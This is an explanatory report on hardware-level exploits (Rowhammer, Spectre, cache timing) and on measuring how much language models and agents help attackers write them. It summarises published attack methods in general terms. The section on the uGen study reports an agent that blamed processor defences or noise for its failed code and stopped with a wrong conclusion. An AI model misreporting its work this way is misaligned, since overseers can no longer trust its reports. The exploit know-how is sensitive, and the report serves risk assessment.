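# Whether language models make hardware-level exploits easier to write, and how AI companies assess the risk

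## What hardware-level exploits are and how Rowhammer works

A hardware-level exploit is code that gains access or data by using the physical or internal behaviour of a chip, or the firmware that controls it, which is the low-level software stored on a device to start or run its hardware. The best-known example is Rowhammer, which changes data in a computer's memory without writing to it. A program rapidly and repeatedly reads certain memory locations, which causes bits in neighbouring locations to flip between 0 and 1. Most attacks on computers exploit mistakes in ordinary programs, which programmers can correct with an update, but an update cannot change how a memory chip behaves electrically.

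If someone asks a language model for code that uses Rowhammer to take over a machine, the company that releases the model has to judge how much an answer would help. An explanation of the effect would add little, because one has been publicly available since 2014. Google researchers also published a program that tests a machine for the effect in 2015. Code that takes over a current machine with its defences active would help an attacker far more. The published examples come from specialist research groups, and nobody has publicly documented a criminal use. Turning the known effect into a working attack is difficult because of how memory works and because of the defences added over twelve years.

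### From leaking cells to flipped bits

Main memory in nearly every computer is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each bit sits in a cell with a transistor that works as a switch and a tiny capacitor that stores the bit as the presence or absence of electric charge. The capacitors leak, so the memory has to refresh every cell at a fixed interval by reading its value and restoring its full charge. The interval is 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 and DDR4 generations and 32 milliseconds in DDR5.

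The memory cells form a grid, and the hardware must open a whole row to read or write any cell in it. To open a row, it raises the voltage on a wire that runs along it, which connects every cell in the row to a buffer. Engineers call this step an activation. The hardware then reads or writes data in the buffer and lowers the voltage to close the row.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, traced the errors to the wire that opens and closes each row. When its voltage goes up and down more than a hundred thousand times between two refreshes, some cells in adjacent rows lose charge faster than they should, and a few lose so much that the chip reads the wrong value. No bits flipped when a control program kept reading from a row that stayed open, so the errors come from opening and closing the row, not from reading it. How the disturbance spreads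 between rows is less certain. Kim and colleagues did not examine the silicon, but offered three hypotheses: electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wires, unintended conductive bridges between components, and lasting damage from energetic electrons. At least one large manufacturer confirmed these as possible causes.

"Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them" (2014) reported Rowhammer errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers, including every module tested that was made in 2012 or 2013. The dates are consistent with the physical explanation, since manufacturers had been packing smaller cells closer together. A smaller cell holds less charge and sits nearer to the rows that can disturb it.

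Operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which memory each may read and write. This protection depends on reads changing nothing and writes changing only the location written to. Rowhammer is a security problem because it lets an ordinary program violate both conditions while accessing only its own memory.

### How one flipped bit becomes control of a machine

A random bit flip that has any noticeable effect will usually crash a program or corrupt a file. Privilege escalation, or gaining more rights on a system than the attacker started with, requires a flip in a location the attacker can exploit. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), in a guest post for Google's Project Zero security team, showed that such locations exist by building two working exploits.

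Seaborn and Dullien's more serious exploit attacked Linux's page tables. An operating system gives each program its own private numbering of memory and uses page tables to translate those numbers into physical locations. A program must never be able to edit its own page tables, because it could then point an entry at any location in the machine, including the operating system's own data. Each entry stores a location as a binary number, so changing one bit makes the entry point somewhere else. Seaborn and Dullien filled much of memory with page tables belonging to their own program, so a changed entry had a good chance of pointing to one of them. Once that happened, the program could rewrite its own translations and reach all of physical memory. It could then gain administrator rights in any of several ways.

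Rowhammer flips often recur in the same cells. In the 2014 experiments, between 73 and 78 per cent of the vulnerable cells in three modules flipped in every one of ten test rounds. An attacker can therefore find a cell that flips in a useful way, then get the operating system to store something valuable there.

Their other exploit escaped from Native Client, a system that checked a program's code for dangerous instructions before running it in isolation. A bit flip could make the code unsafe after the check had finished, and the exploit could use 13 per cent of the possible flips. Google blocked the exploit by banning one processor instruction from Native Client programs. Linux could not do the same, because the processors of the time gave operating systems no way to stop ordinary programs from using that instruction.

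Fifteen of the 29 laptops tested showed bit flips. Seaborn and Dullien warned that the sample was too small to be representative and that a laptop without flips might still be vulnerable to a better attempt, and later findings have supported them.

### Twelve years of attack and defence

The obvious defence is to refresh memory more often, but refreshing it often enough to prevent flips takes up too much of the memory's time. Kim and colleagues calculated that protecting one of their more vulnerable modules this way would have taken between 11 and 35 per cent of its time, compared with 1.4 to 4.5 per cent for normal refreshing. A smaller increase in the refresh rate only slows the attacker down. Seaborn and Dullien needed less than five minutes to cause a flip on one laptop, and almost forty after a firmware update that they guessed had raised the refresh rate.

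Kim and colleagues preferred a lower-overhead method that needs no counters. Each time a row closes, the memory controller (the circuit that manages access to memory) refreshes one of the row's two neighbours with a small probability *p*. The probability that a particular neighbour is not refreshed during *N* activations is (1 − *p*/2)^*N*. For *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 100,000, this is about 2 in 10²², and the chance of it happening during a full year of continuous attack is roughly 1 in 10¹³. The controller must know which rows are physically next to each other, which manufacturers did not disclose.

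Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stops the great majority of Rowhammer errors, but a patient attacker can look for the rest. ECC memory stores extra bits alongside the data, and the common form can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. With three or more, it may miss the error or change the data to something else that is wrong. In the worst module in the 2014 paper, about 9.7 million 64-bit blocks had one flip, some 182,000 had two, and 2,266 had three or four.

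For DDR4, manufacturers instead built target row refresh (TRR) into the memory chips. A small circuit detects rows with suspiciously many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. Jattke (2025), in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, explains that the circuit can track only a few rows, so attackers added decoy rows to occupy it. An early version of this attack caused flips on 13 of 42 DDR4 devices. Blacksmith, a tool that Jattke and others presented in 2022, automatically searches for activation sequences that a given chip does not detect, and it caused flips on all 40 devices they tested. Manufacturers had kept the TRR designs secret, which delayed attacks, but the defence failed once attackers understood how it worked.

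DDR5 resisted Rowhammer better for a while. On a recent AMD processor, Jattke's group at first got bit flips from only one of ten DDR5 modules. To check whether the cells themselves had improved, the group built a device that sits between the processor and memory and suppresses refreshes, then used it to measure how much hammering it takes to flip a bit. Two modules, one from Samsung and one from Micron, were about as fragile as DDR4, so the added resistance had to come largely from the defences around the cells.

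*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats those defences too. The team worked out how TRR behaves in DDR5 chips and found far fewer gaps than in DDR4, spread over thousands of refreshes. The attack has to stay in step with all these refreshes, and it corrects itself when it misses one. It flipped bits on all 15 devices tested, but every one came from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM maker. The result cannot be assumed to hold for Samsung or Micron chips, whose TRR circuits may work differently. On a standard DDR5 machine with default settings, the attack obtained root, the highest level of rights, in as little as 109 seconds. That time covers only running the finished exploit. The research behind it needed purpose-built test boards to send commands directly to the memory.

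The next fix counts activations, as an earlier defense did, but it counts them for every row, so an attacker cannot overwhelm it with decoys. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes this standard, called PRAC, under which the memory alerts the system when a row has too many activations. Machines without PRAC will be in use for years. According to Google, the DDR5 systems in use when it wrote did not support the standard, but upcoming versions of DDR5 and of LPDDR6, a low-power type of memory, will.

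### The attack moves to graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory, usually a type called GDDR, and until 2025 nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked there. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, and none on the two other GPUs tested, an A100 in the cloud and an RTX 3080 in a laptop. Those few flips were enough to damage the accuracy of a machine-learning model held in the card's memory.

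Within about a year, three further attacks used bit flips in GPU memory to escalate privileges by corrupting the GPU's page tables. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only when the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was disabled. *GPUBreach* (2026) reported an escalation from the GPU to the main processor with the IOMMU enabled. All three attacks relied on a small number of flips, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, which repairs isolated flips.

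*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overturned that advice. Earlier GPU attacks spent as much effort on decoy rows as on the rows that cause the flips. GPUThor puts more of the effort into the second group and produces far more flips. The paper's headline figure is up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer, but that compares different cards. On the same A6000, GPUHammer produced 16 flips per gigabyte, GDDRHammer 758, and GPUThor about 114,000, roughly 150 times the previous best. Across four card models, the team found 387 places where two bits flipped in one ECC block and 2 places where three did.

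With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disables the card until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues also achieved privilege escalation with ECC on. ECC can miss triple flips, and after the card detects a double flip, it keeps running long enough for a program to use the corrupted data. They tested ECC only on the A6000, because their other cards were in a cloud whose provider did not offer the setting. All four models belong to one NVIDIA generation, Ampere. The clean results for the A100 and RTX 3080 are little evidence that those cards are safe, because they come from the weakest attack in the series.

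### Attacks that read instead of write

Cache-timing attacks target the cache, a small, fast store where the processor keeps copies of recently used data because main memory is much slower. Programs running on the same chip often share part of this cache. An attacker can put the cache into a known state, let another program run, and then time a few memory reads. Whether each read is fast or slow reveals which locations the other program has used. If that program is encryption software that reads different locations depending on a secret key, enough measurements can expose the key. The attack works without changing any data or requiring any program to exceed its permissions.

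Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, uses the same kind of measurement to recover a program's secret data. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the cache still holds whatever those instructions fetched. An attacker who can influence the prediction can make a victim program briefly fetch a memory location that depends on a secret, then work out the secret by timing memory accesses. Jattke says earlier attacks of this type leaked metadata, such as which memory locations a program had accessed, while Spectre and its relatives leak the data itself. He also thinks they are easier to fix than Rowhammer, through updates to the processor's internal code or a new generation of chips. That may be too optimistic, since many more variants followed the first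 patches.

### Four classes that are easy to confuse

Cache timing attacks and Spectre are microarchitectural attacks, which infer secrets from a processor's internal state. News coverage tends to group them with Rowhammer, firmware bugs and almost any exploit with a chip's name in the headline. The differences matter when someone claims that a language model "can write hardware exploits".

| Class | What the attacker relies on | Usual result | Where a repair comes from |
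|---|---|---|---|
| Memory disturbance, such as Rowhammer | Electrical interference between memory cells | Changes to data that no program wrote | New memory designs; partial relief from firmware settings |
| Microarchitectural leakage, such as cache timing and Spectre | Traces of other programs' work inside the processor | Disclosure of secrets, with the data left intact | Processor updates, new processors, rewritten software |
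| Flaws in firmware | A programming mistake in low-level software | Control of a device beneath its operating system | An update from the device's maker |
| Software flaws exploited despite a hardware defence | A programming mistake in ordinary software, and a way around a chip feature that should contain it | Control of a program or the operating system | An update from the software's maker |

The last row, which includes the exploit against Apple's M5 chip, falls outside the definition of a hardware-level exploit because the attacker manages to exploit a software mistake even though the chip behaves as designed. Firmware flaws fall inside the definition, but finding one resembles ordinary software security work, in which someone reads code and looks for an error. Rowhammer code may neither contain nor target such an error. Whether it works depends on the electrical behaviour of a particular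 piece of memory, which varies even between chips of the same model.

Part of the confusion is that a Rowhammer exploit and a Linux kernel bug can both give an attacker root. Real attacks also combine categories. *GPUBreach* starts with memory disturbance, but its conclusion calls for reassessing how far driver software on the main processor should trust the GPU, which is a software question. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who uses timing measurements to learn how a GPU lays out its memory, so their disturbance attack relies on a leakage technique. When a model completes a chain like this, it matters which steps it built. If it writes the software half, starting from a bit flip that somebody else supplies, it has shown skill at software exploitation but given very little evidence that it can carry out Rowhammer.

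### A chat model and an agent

The request at the start went to a chat model, which returns text. The person who asked has to compile the code, run it, work out why it failed and tell the model what happened. An agent is a language model that runs tools, reads the results and continues over many steps. With a test machine, it can do all of that itself, hundreds of times if necessary.

The two are about equal at explaining Rowhammer but differ greatly at writing an exploit that works, because every attack described above was developed through measurement. Someone ran code on real memory, counted the bit flips and changed the code. A chat model can write a plausible first draft, which a skilled user may find useful. An unskilled user has no easy way to tell a program that nearly works from one that never could, since neither produces any flips.

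An agent's advantage depends on what hardware it can reach. In a typical sandbox, which is a generic rented virtual machine, it can confirm that the code compiles and runs, but it learns nothing about memory the sandbox doesn't have. Even with the right machine, an agent may be unable to do some of the work, since the research behind Phoenix also needed the special boards. GPUThor is more worrying because three of its four cards were in a cloud, where an attacker can do little except run programs and time them, and an agent can do both.

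A model sold as a chat service can become an agent once a developer connects it to a compiler and a terminal. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer can do this without the original company's knowledge. A test conducted only in a chat window therefore doesn't measure what the model can do as an agent, and it probably understates the model's ability to write exploits that depend on repeated measurement.

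## Identify what makes these exploits hard to write

Someone who wants a working Rowhammer attack has to understand the published research, write low-level code, adapt it to a particular machine, get it running on the target, and turn a flipped bit into access they can use. A language model mostly supplies text, which helps a lot with some of these tasks and very little with others.

| Job | What text can supply | What text can't supply |
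|---|---|---|
| Understanding the literature | Nearly everything: explanations, comparisons, which attack suits which memory | Details of defences that manufacturers keep secret |
| Writing low-level code | A draft that compiles and follows a published method | Evidence that the code has the intended effect on real memory |
| Adapting it to one chip | A plan for what to measure, and help reading the results | The measurements themselves |
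| Getting code onto the target | Advice on possible ways in | An account on the machine, or a victim who runs the program |
| Turning a fault into access | Published methods for corrupting page tables or keys | A flip in a useful place |

### Adapting an attack to one machine

The third job is where experts have spent much of their effort. In *ZenHammer*, Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues (2024) tried to move Rowhammer from Intel processors to AMD ones. The team was well prepared, with ten years of papers to draw on and two members who had helped write Blacksmith, the tool that searches for working attacks automatically. They still had to work out how AMD processors spread data across the memory chips, which AMD keeps secret. Even then, *ZenHammer* reports very few bit flips, on five of ten DDR4 modules with one generation of AMD processor and on none with the next. Further research raised those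 counts to seven and six. The team made this improvement by running experiments to learn how the processors behaved.

They then tried ten DDR5 modules. One produced about 42,000 flips and the other nine produced none. An attacker who owned only the first module would conclude that the code worked, but it would probably fail on the next machine. SecurityWeek reported AMD's response to the research, which was that susceptibility depends on the memory device, its vendor, the technology and the system's settings.

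The one-in-ten result is a poor guide to how safe DDR5 is, though. About eighteen months later, the *Phoenix* attack succeeded on all 15 modules tested, all from SK Hynix. The two results aren't directly comparable, but both depend on how much the attackers had learned about the hardware as well as on the hardware itself.

An attacker needs to know which memory rows are neighbours, and has to find out without the memory makers' help. Intel needs the same information to defend against these attacks. *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026) describes a defence in Intel's memory controllers that refreshes the rows an attacker is likely to disturb. Like the method Kim and colleagues preferred, it works only if the controller knows which rows are neighbours. Memory chips shuffle their row numbers internally and replace defective rows with spares, so two rows with consecutive numbers may be far apart.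 Intel studies the modules to find out how much this matters, and works with the makers to get better information.

The last job transfers more easily. ZenHammer took three exploits from earlier papers and checked whether the new flips would support them. An exploit that attacks page tables was possible on seven modules, one that recovers a login key on six, and one that defeats Linux's password check on four. Each took less than five minutes on average. So published methods can often be reused once there are plenty of flips, although some modules never flip a bit in the right place.

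### What the attacker already has

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it adds to all this. Uplift is the rise in a person's chance of success with the model, compared with the tools they already have:

uplift = P(success with the model and existing tools) − P(success with existing tools)

Testers need a separate figure for each kind of user, because people get stuck in different places and an average would hide those differences. A novice may never understand the papers. A skilled programmer can write the code but may not know why it produces no bit flips. A specialist knows why, has plenty of spare memory modules, and mostly wants to save time.

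Testers can easily set the second term in the formula, the chance of success without the model, too low. If they forget that Google's researchers published a Rowhammer test program in 2015, they will give a model credit for reproducing something that anyone can download. Uplift can also fall while attacks get easier. When researchers release a better tool, everyone's chance of succeeding without the model rises, so the model adds less.

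Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, came close to measuring how much published code helps a novice, though only up to the first bit flip. They put seven public Rowhammer tools into one package that runs without expert input, gave it away online and on thousands of USB sticks, and asked people to send in the results. By June 2025 they had 1,006 sets of results from 822 machines, and 126 of those sets (12.5 per cent) showed bit flips. None of the 83 DDR5 systems showed a flip, but the package didn't include the ZenHammer tool.

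Many of the attempts failed before any proper hammering began. Most of the attack tools need to know how a machine maps addresses onto its memory chips, and the five other public tools used to work out this mapping succeeded in only 453 of 1,006 cases. Blacksmith flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules in its original tests, but in only 40 of the 299 runs it completed here. Some of that gap comes from machines Blacksmith wasn't designed for, and some from limited running time. Some is probably also because no expert was there to notice that a setting was wrong.

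Success also depended heavily on the hardware. The tools flipped bits in 15.8 per cent of the results from Intel machines and 1.3 per cent of those from AMD machines. This gap reflects the tools more than the processors, since nearly all the tools were written for Intel. The package also found flips on about 30 per cent of Samsung and SK Hynix modules but only 2.4 per cent of Micron's. Heckel and colleagues couldn't tell whether Micron's defences are better or the existing attacks happen to suit the other two makers.

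The 12.5 per cent figure undercounts vulnerable machines, as the study acknowledges. Flips occurred in 4.7 per cent of three-hour runs and 30.7 per cent of sixty-hour runs, although the long runs were mostly on the university's own computers. But the figure overstates what an attacker could do. The USB stick started its own operating system, with memory settings that an intruder with an ordinary account usually can't turn on. The study also produced flips without using them in an attack, and the paper says that using the package for real attacks "would require serious engineering effort".

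Testers can use these results as a baseline for judging a model. A model that helps a novice install and run the seven tools has added very little, but an agent that could find the memory layout on most of the machines where the public tools failed would have automated something that Heckel and colleagues call an open problem.

### Automated search without a chatbot

The baseline also includes programs that search for attacks automatically. Blacksmith does this by fuzzing, which means trying huge numbers of partly random inputs and keeping the ones that do something interesting. *μRL* (Tol, Derya and Sunar, 2025) describes a more selective search for Spectre-type microarchitectural leaks that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a score.

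In μRL, a small neural network builds a sequence of up to ten processor instructions, one at a time, and the computer runs the sequence. A sequence scores higher if it makes the processor do a lot of work that is later discarded, and higher still if a test recovers data through the cache. Long sequences score less than short ones with the same effect. The network gradually learns to choose promising combinations more often, which matters because one of the two Intel processors in the study offered 12,598 instructions.

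The longest training runs took 4.5 days on one processor and 10.5 days on the other. The team then checked the best sequences by hand and identified eight kinds of leak that, as far as they knew, nobody had documented. These demonstrations showed that data could leak under test conditions, but they were not finished attacks on a victim.

μRL does contain a language model of a sort. A pre-trained model turns each instruction sequence into a list of numbers that the network can use, and the team paid $2.46 in total for this service. But no chatbot wrote the code or reasoned about the processor. Someone testing a new chatbot should therefore count μRL among the existing tools, and shouldn't credit the chatbot with leaks that a search like this could find in a week or two.

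### Why an eightfold gain can be small

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a novice already has an account on the target machine, which leaves four stages. Each number is the novice's chance of passing a stage after passing the earlier ones, so the overall chance is the product of all four.

| | Literature | Code | Adapting | Access | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
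| Model helps with code | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Model helps with the last three stages | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25.6% |

A model that writes much better code makes this novice eight times as likely to succeed, but the chance of success rises by only 0.7 percentage points, and the novice still fails more than 99 times in 100. With help on all of the last three stages, the chance rises by 25.5 points.

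The same coding help makes a much bigger difference to someone who can already do the hardware work. A person whose chances at the last two stages are 0.8 without any model, but who is as bad at writing the code as the novice, would start with a 3.2 per cent chance of success. The model would raise that to 25.6 per cent, a gain of 22.4 points, which is 32 times the novice's gain. Real specialists can usually write code, so few people will fit this description exactly. But the example shows why a test with novices alone could miss the users who benefit most.

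A small uplift could still matter in two ways. First, if ten thousand people tried, the expected number of successes would go from 10 to 80, and any one of them could publish the result for everyone else to use. Second, a stage with a 0.2 chance of success rises to about 0.89 after ten tries if the tries are independent. In practice they won't be independent, because a wrong idea about the hardware will spoil all ten, but an agent connected to the right machine can still easily keep trying.

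### Is discovery the hard part?

A counterargument to most of this is that the hard part was discovering that Rowhammer or Spectre was possible at all. Once somebody has described the effect in a paragraph, the argument goes, the code is relatively easy to write.

The early history gives this view some support. Kim and colleagues described Rowhammer publicly in 2014, and Seaborn and Dullien had two working exploits the following year. But those exploits attacked memory made before manufacturers had built in serious defences. ZenHammer is a better guide to the present. It started with a known effect and working code for Intel machines, but at first could not trigger Rowhammer on one generation of AMD processors.

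Lack of interest, not just difficulty, accounts for some of the ten years between the first paper and ZenHammer. The ZenHammer team thinks AMD got little attention because early experiments had found many more flips on Intel systems, so other researchers worked on those. The poor results from the first attempt and the need for another round of research before anyone could flip bits reliably on DDR5 are harder to explain by lack of interest.

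μRL makes discovery look cheaper than the argument assumes, but only for a certain kind of discovery. Its authors already knew what a leak of this type looks like, and they built a published cache-timing test into the score. The search found new relatives of Spectre. That is very different from suspecting, before 2018, that discarded instructions could give away secrets. It is also hard to test whether a language model could have had that idea, because current models have read about Spectre in their training data.

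For an attacker using known methods, the porting view is closer to the truth, because once someone discovers an effect, everyone can read about it, but it still has to be adapted to each new processor, memory maker and defence. Discovery matters for a separate risk, that a model finds a new class of fault for which no defence exists. A company would learn almost nothing about that risk from a test of known attacks.

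### Who would choose Rowhammer

Few attackers have an obvious reason to do any of this work. In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 papers that present attacks and knew of no use of Rowhammer outside academia. They also criticised the papers for unrealistic scenarios and for assuming that attackers can do more than they can. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, which covers research disclosed in April 2026, Sims also says there have been no reports of real-world use. Cojocar and Leong's July 2026 review for Intel doesn't mention any real-world use either. Tol and colleagues had seen no real-life exploit of the leaks that μRL looks for.

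Twelve years without a confirmed case is reasonable evidence that Rowhammer isn't a common choice, but not proof that nobody has used it. A flipped bit can look like an ordinary memory fault, and a victim who discovers that a key was stolen may never learn how the thief got it.

The likely reason is that other attacks are easier. A criminal can send a fake login page to thousands of people, try passwords from an old leak, or use a known bug on machines whose owners haven't updated them. None of these depends on who made the machine's memory. Rowhammer is useful only once the attacker is running code on the machine, and by then a software bug may achieve the same result with less work.

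A hardware-level exploit makes more sense for an attacker who already has a foothold on a well-maintained machine but has no software bug to use. Cloud computing is the obvious setting, since strangers rent space on the same hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the bit flips caused by the Phoenix attack could be used against the login keys of another customer's virtual machine on the same computer. An intelligence agency, or a company that sells exploits to one, might have the money and patience to develop such an attack.

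Such a buyer might also like that no update can repair a memory chip. Taneja and Qureshi (2026) point out in *From Fleet to Lab* that large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers, so vulnerable DDR5 modules could remain in service for more than a decade.

However, the attack may stop working while the memory is still in use. Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix on the test machines. Microsoft has built a Rowhammer defence into its Azure Cobalt 200 chip, which suggests that it takes the threat seriously. The defence could make some of the most attractive targets harder to attack.

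The FLIPPYRAM study rates attackers' motive higher. It argues that having 10 to 20 per cent of systems vulnerable is enough for attackers to consider Rowhammer, and that better techniques might raise the share to between 20 and 40 per cent. That would suit someone who attacks many machines and doesn't care which ones are compromised, but such an attacker also has the most easier methods to choose from. Someone who wants one particular server needs that server to be vulnerable, so the overall share is not much help.

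A language model could change these choices by reducing the expert effort required. It would also have to make Rowhammer easier relative to ordinary software exploits, which an agent can practise on almost any rented machine without a particular memory chip.

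## Examine the tests on processor-level attack code

Spectre and cache-timing attacks are the easiest hardware-level exploits to test a language model on, because they run on ordinary processors and the tester can plant a secret and check whether the code recovers it. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on writing both kinds of attack, first using only what the models had learned in training and then with notes derived from expert code. The models were GPT-4o from May 2024, Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from July 2025.

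### Writing an attack without expert notes

In this first test, each model had ten runs at each attack on a computer with an AMD processor. The models already worked as agents rather than in a chat window. One agent wrote the code and another ran it and reported the result. If the code failed, the agents could revise it several times. They also had tools for measuring the processor and a researcher's precise description of the task and the victim program.

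GPT-4o produced a working Spectre proof of concept (code that shows an attack can work, usually under test conditions) in two of its ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder produced none, and no model produced a working cache attack. GPT-4o, the oldest model, did best on Spectre, but a gap of two runs in ten could easily be luck.

A model can score zero even when its code is close to working. According to Dipta and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder got each part of the Spectre attack right in more than half of its runs, but never got them all right in the same run, and one wrong part is enough to stop the leak. Suppose an attack has ten parts and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the whole attack works only 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95 per cent for each part, it works 60 per cent of the time. A model that is somewhat better at each part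 could therefore go from rarely to usually succeeding, and a test that counts only finished attacks would give little warning.

All three models were at least ten months old when the study came out in May 2026, so their unaided scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### Writing an attack with expert notes

To build uGen, the team started from working attacks and labelled what each part did. The system compared the models' failed attempts with this reference code and wrote short notes on each model's recurring mistakes. If a note didn't help, a human expert revised it. The finished system then wrote each attack from scratch, looking up the notes as it went. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

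| Model | Spectre, no notes | Spectre, full system | Cache attack, no notes | Cache attack, full system | Average cost, Spectre / cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $2.30 / $1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $3.01 / $1.57 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | $1.25 / $1.22 |

Claude Sonnet 4 went from no successes on Spectre to the best score of the three. It also needed the least help, with five notes for Spectre and no expert revisions. GPT-4o needed eight notes, and an expert had to revise five of them. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model's unaided score is a poor predictor of its score with good notes.

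The abstract makes the system sound slightly better than the results do. It gives a cost of $1.25 and a time of under four minutes for a working proof of concept, but no single result has both figures. The $1.25 average is for Qwen3-Coder's Spectre runs, which took 349 seconds, or nearly six minutes. The only average time below four minutes is 223 seconds, for Claude Sonnet 4's cache attack runs, which cost $1.57. The abstract's top success rate of 100 per cent comes from one model on one ARM processor.

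The mismatch makes little practical difference, since all these costs are trivial for an attacker. More importantly, the costs include only the charge for using the models, not the work of the experts who wrote the reference attacks and revised the notes.

Dipta and colleagues also ran the system on an Intel processor and an ARM one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded at Spectre in 80 per cent of runs on Intel and all ten on ARM. GPT-4o succeeded in 60 per cent of runs on each of the three processors, and Qwen3-Coder in 70 per cent. For the cache attack, every success rate was 70 or 80 per cent. These processors differ in their instructions and timing, so an expert normally has to rewrite and retune an attack to move it from one to another. With the notes and measuring tools, the agents moved the attacks without anyone rewriting them.

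The team also changed the victim program. From a public list of 15 examples of vulnerable code, it chose five that the reference attack couldn't exploit without changes. Success rates ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, with only five runs for each model and example. The system therefore did more than copy its reference code, although all the examples were variations on the same known weakness.

### Knowledge and hardware feedback

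The team removed some parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. They ran each setup ten times, always using Qwen3-Coder to write a Spectre attack for the ARM processor.

| Expert notes | Tools for measuring the hardware | Who does the work | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | One agent | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | One agent | 50% |
| Yes | No | Separate agents write and check | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | Separate agents write and check | 70% |

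Adding the notes to a single agent raised its success rate from 0 to 50 per cent, so this model lacked some of the knowledge it needed. Separate agents went from 10 to 70 per cent when they gained the measuring tools. They could compile and run code with or without these tools, so the improvement came from information about the processor that helped them work out why an attack had failed.

It is less clear whether having a separate agent check the code helps. The evidence is the rise from 50 to 70 per cent, a difference of only two runs. The second and third setups differ in two respects, although the paper says that neighbouring setups differ in exactly one, so the drop from 50 to 10 per cent doesn't show the effect of either difference on its own.

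The single agent without notes also judged its own work badly. When its code leaked nothing, it often attributed this to the processor's defences or measurement noise, and stopped too early with a wrong conclusion. A model's claim that its exploit works is therefore poor evidence, and someone has to check whether the code leaked the secret.

These results fit the view that text alone isn't enough to adapt an attack to a chip. But they show that an agent can do much of the adapting itself if someone supplies the right background and lets it measure the processor. That makes a test in a generic sandbox less reassuring for a company.

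### Would it help a novice?

Dipta and colleagues write that a "non-expert user" could operate the finished system. Their five research questions compare models, processors and victim programs, but none involves a person trying to use the system. The user also has to describe the victim program and choose which parts of the attack the system should look up, so a complete beginner may not know what to enter.

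The study also has no baseline for what a novice could do without a model. It acknowledges that working examples of most well-known microarchitectural attacks are already public. Anyone can download one, and it may work straight away on the processor it was written for. The system's 90 per cent success rate therefore isn't a 90-percentage-point uplift. Uplift would probably be larger for someone who needed to adapt an example to a different processor or victim, but nobody measured how often people manage that on their own.

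A success in the laboratory was also much easier than a real theft. A Spectre run counted as a success if the code recovered at least half the bytes of a secret the team had chosen. If the secret were a random 16-byte encryption key, an attacker who had half of it and knew which bytes were correct would still face 2⁶⁴ possible values for the rest, about 18 quintillion. For the cache attack, the code only had to produce a measurable difference in timing when the victim program ran, without recovering a key or anything else of value.

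The agents' task description also included the secret, so code could appear to work by just printing it. This is why it matters that the checking agent looked for signs of a leak in the hardware. A real attacker doesn't know the secret in advance and has to find vulnerable code in somebody else's program, then get an attack running on the same machine.

The result still matters. The person most likely to benefit is a competent programmer who has access to the target processor and understands roughly what the attack should do, but lacks the experience to make it work. The paper predicts that malware developers will eventually use language models for such attacks, but argues that the system favours defenders for now, because a defender needs only a proof of concept to show that a machine is vulnerable, while an attacker would have much more work to do.

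The study is less informative about refusals. The researchers say some models wouldn't write working attack code and offered an outline instead. They asked openly for a proof of concept and didn't try to bypass the models' safeguards. In their discussion, they don't say which models refused or how often. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 clearly complied often enough for the system to work most of the time, but it is unknown how many of the failures were refusals and how many happened because the model couldn't do the task.

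The team made both the source code and the expert notes public. It had found no new vulnerability and expected defenders to use the system to test their own machines. But the notes took Qwen3-Coder from no successes to five in ten, so an attacker who can download them no longer starts from the unaided score. The damage is limited because the attacks are well known and because success rates dropped significantly when one model used notes written for another, although the paper gives no figures for the drop. A tester assessing a new model should still count the public notes among the tools attackers already have.

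### Finding out how a processor works

Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the measuring work more directly with a system called *ProcReverser*. They gave agents access to a processor and asked them about its internal behaviour, such as whether its cores share a cache. The 26 questions covered properties that matter for Spectre attacks or for defences against them. The agents, which all used GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, planned an experiment, wrote and ran the test programs, and drew a conclusion from the measurements.

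On the XuanTie C910, a commercial chip, independent sources gave the team reliable answers to 16 of the questions. The agents tried each one five times, which makes 80 attempts, and got 65 right. On a simulated processor, 20 questions had reliable answers, and the agents got 83 of 100 attempts right. The team kept the answers from the agents and reported two scores. If *N* is the number of questions and *cᵢ* is the number of correct attempts at question *i*, then:

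Pass@1 = (*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *c_N*) / 5*N*

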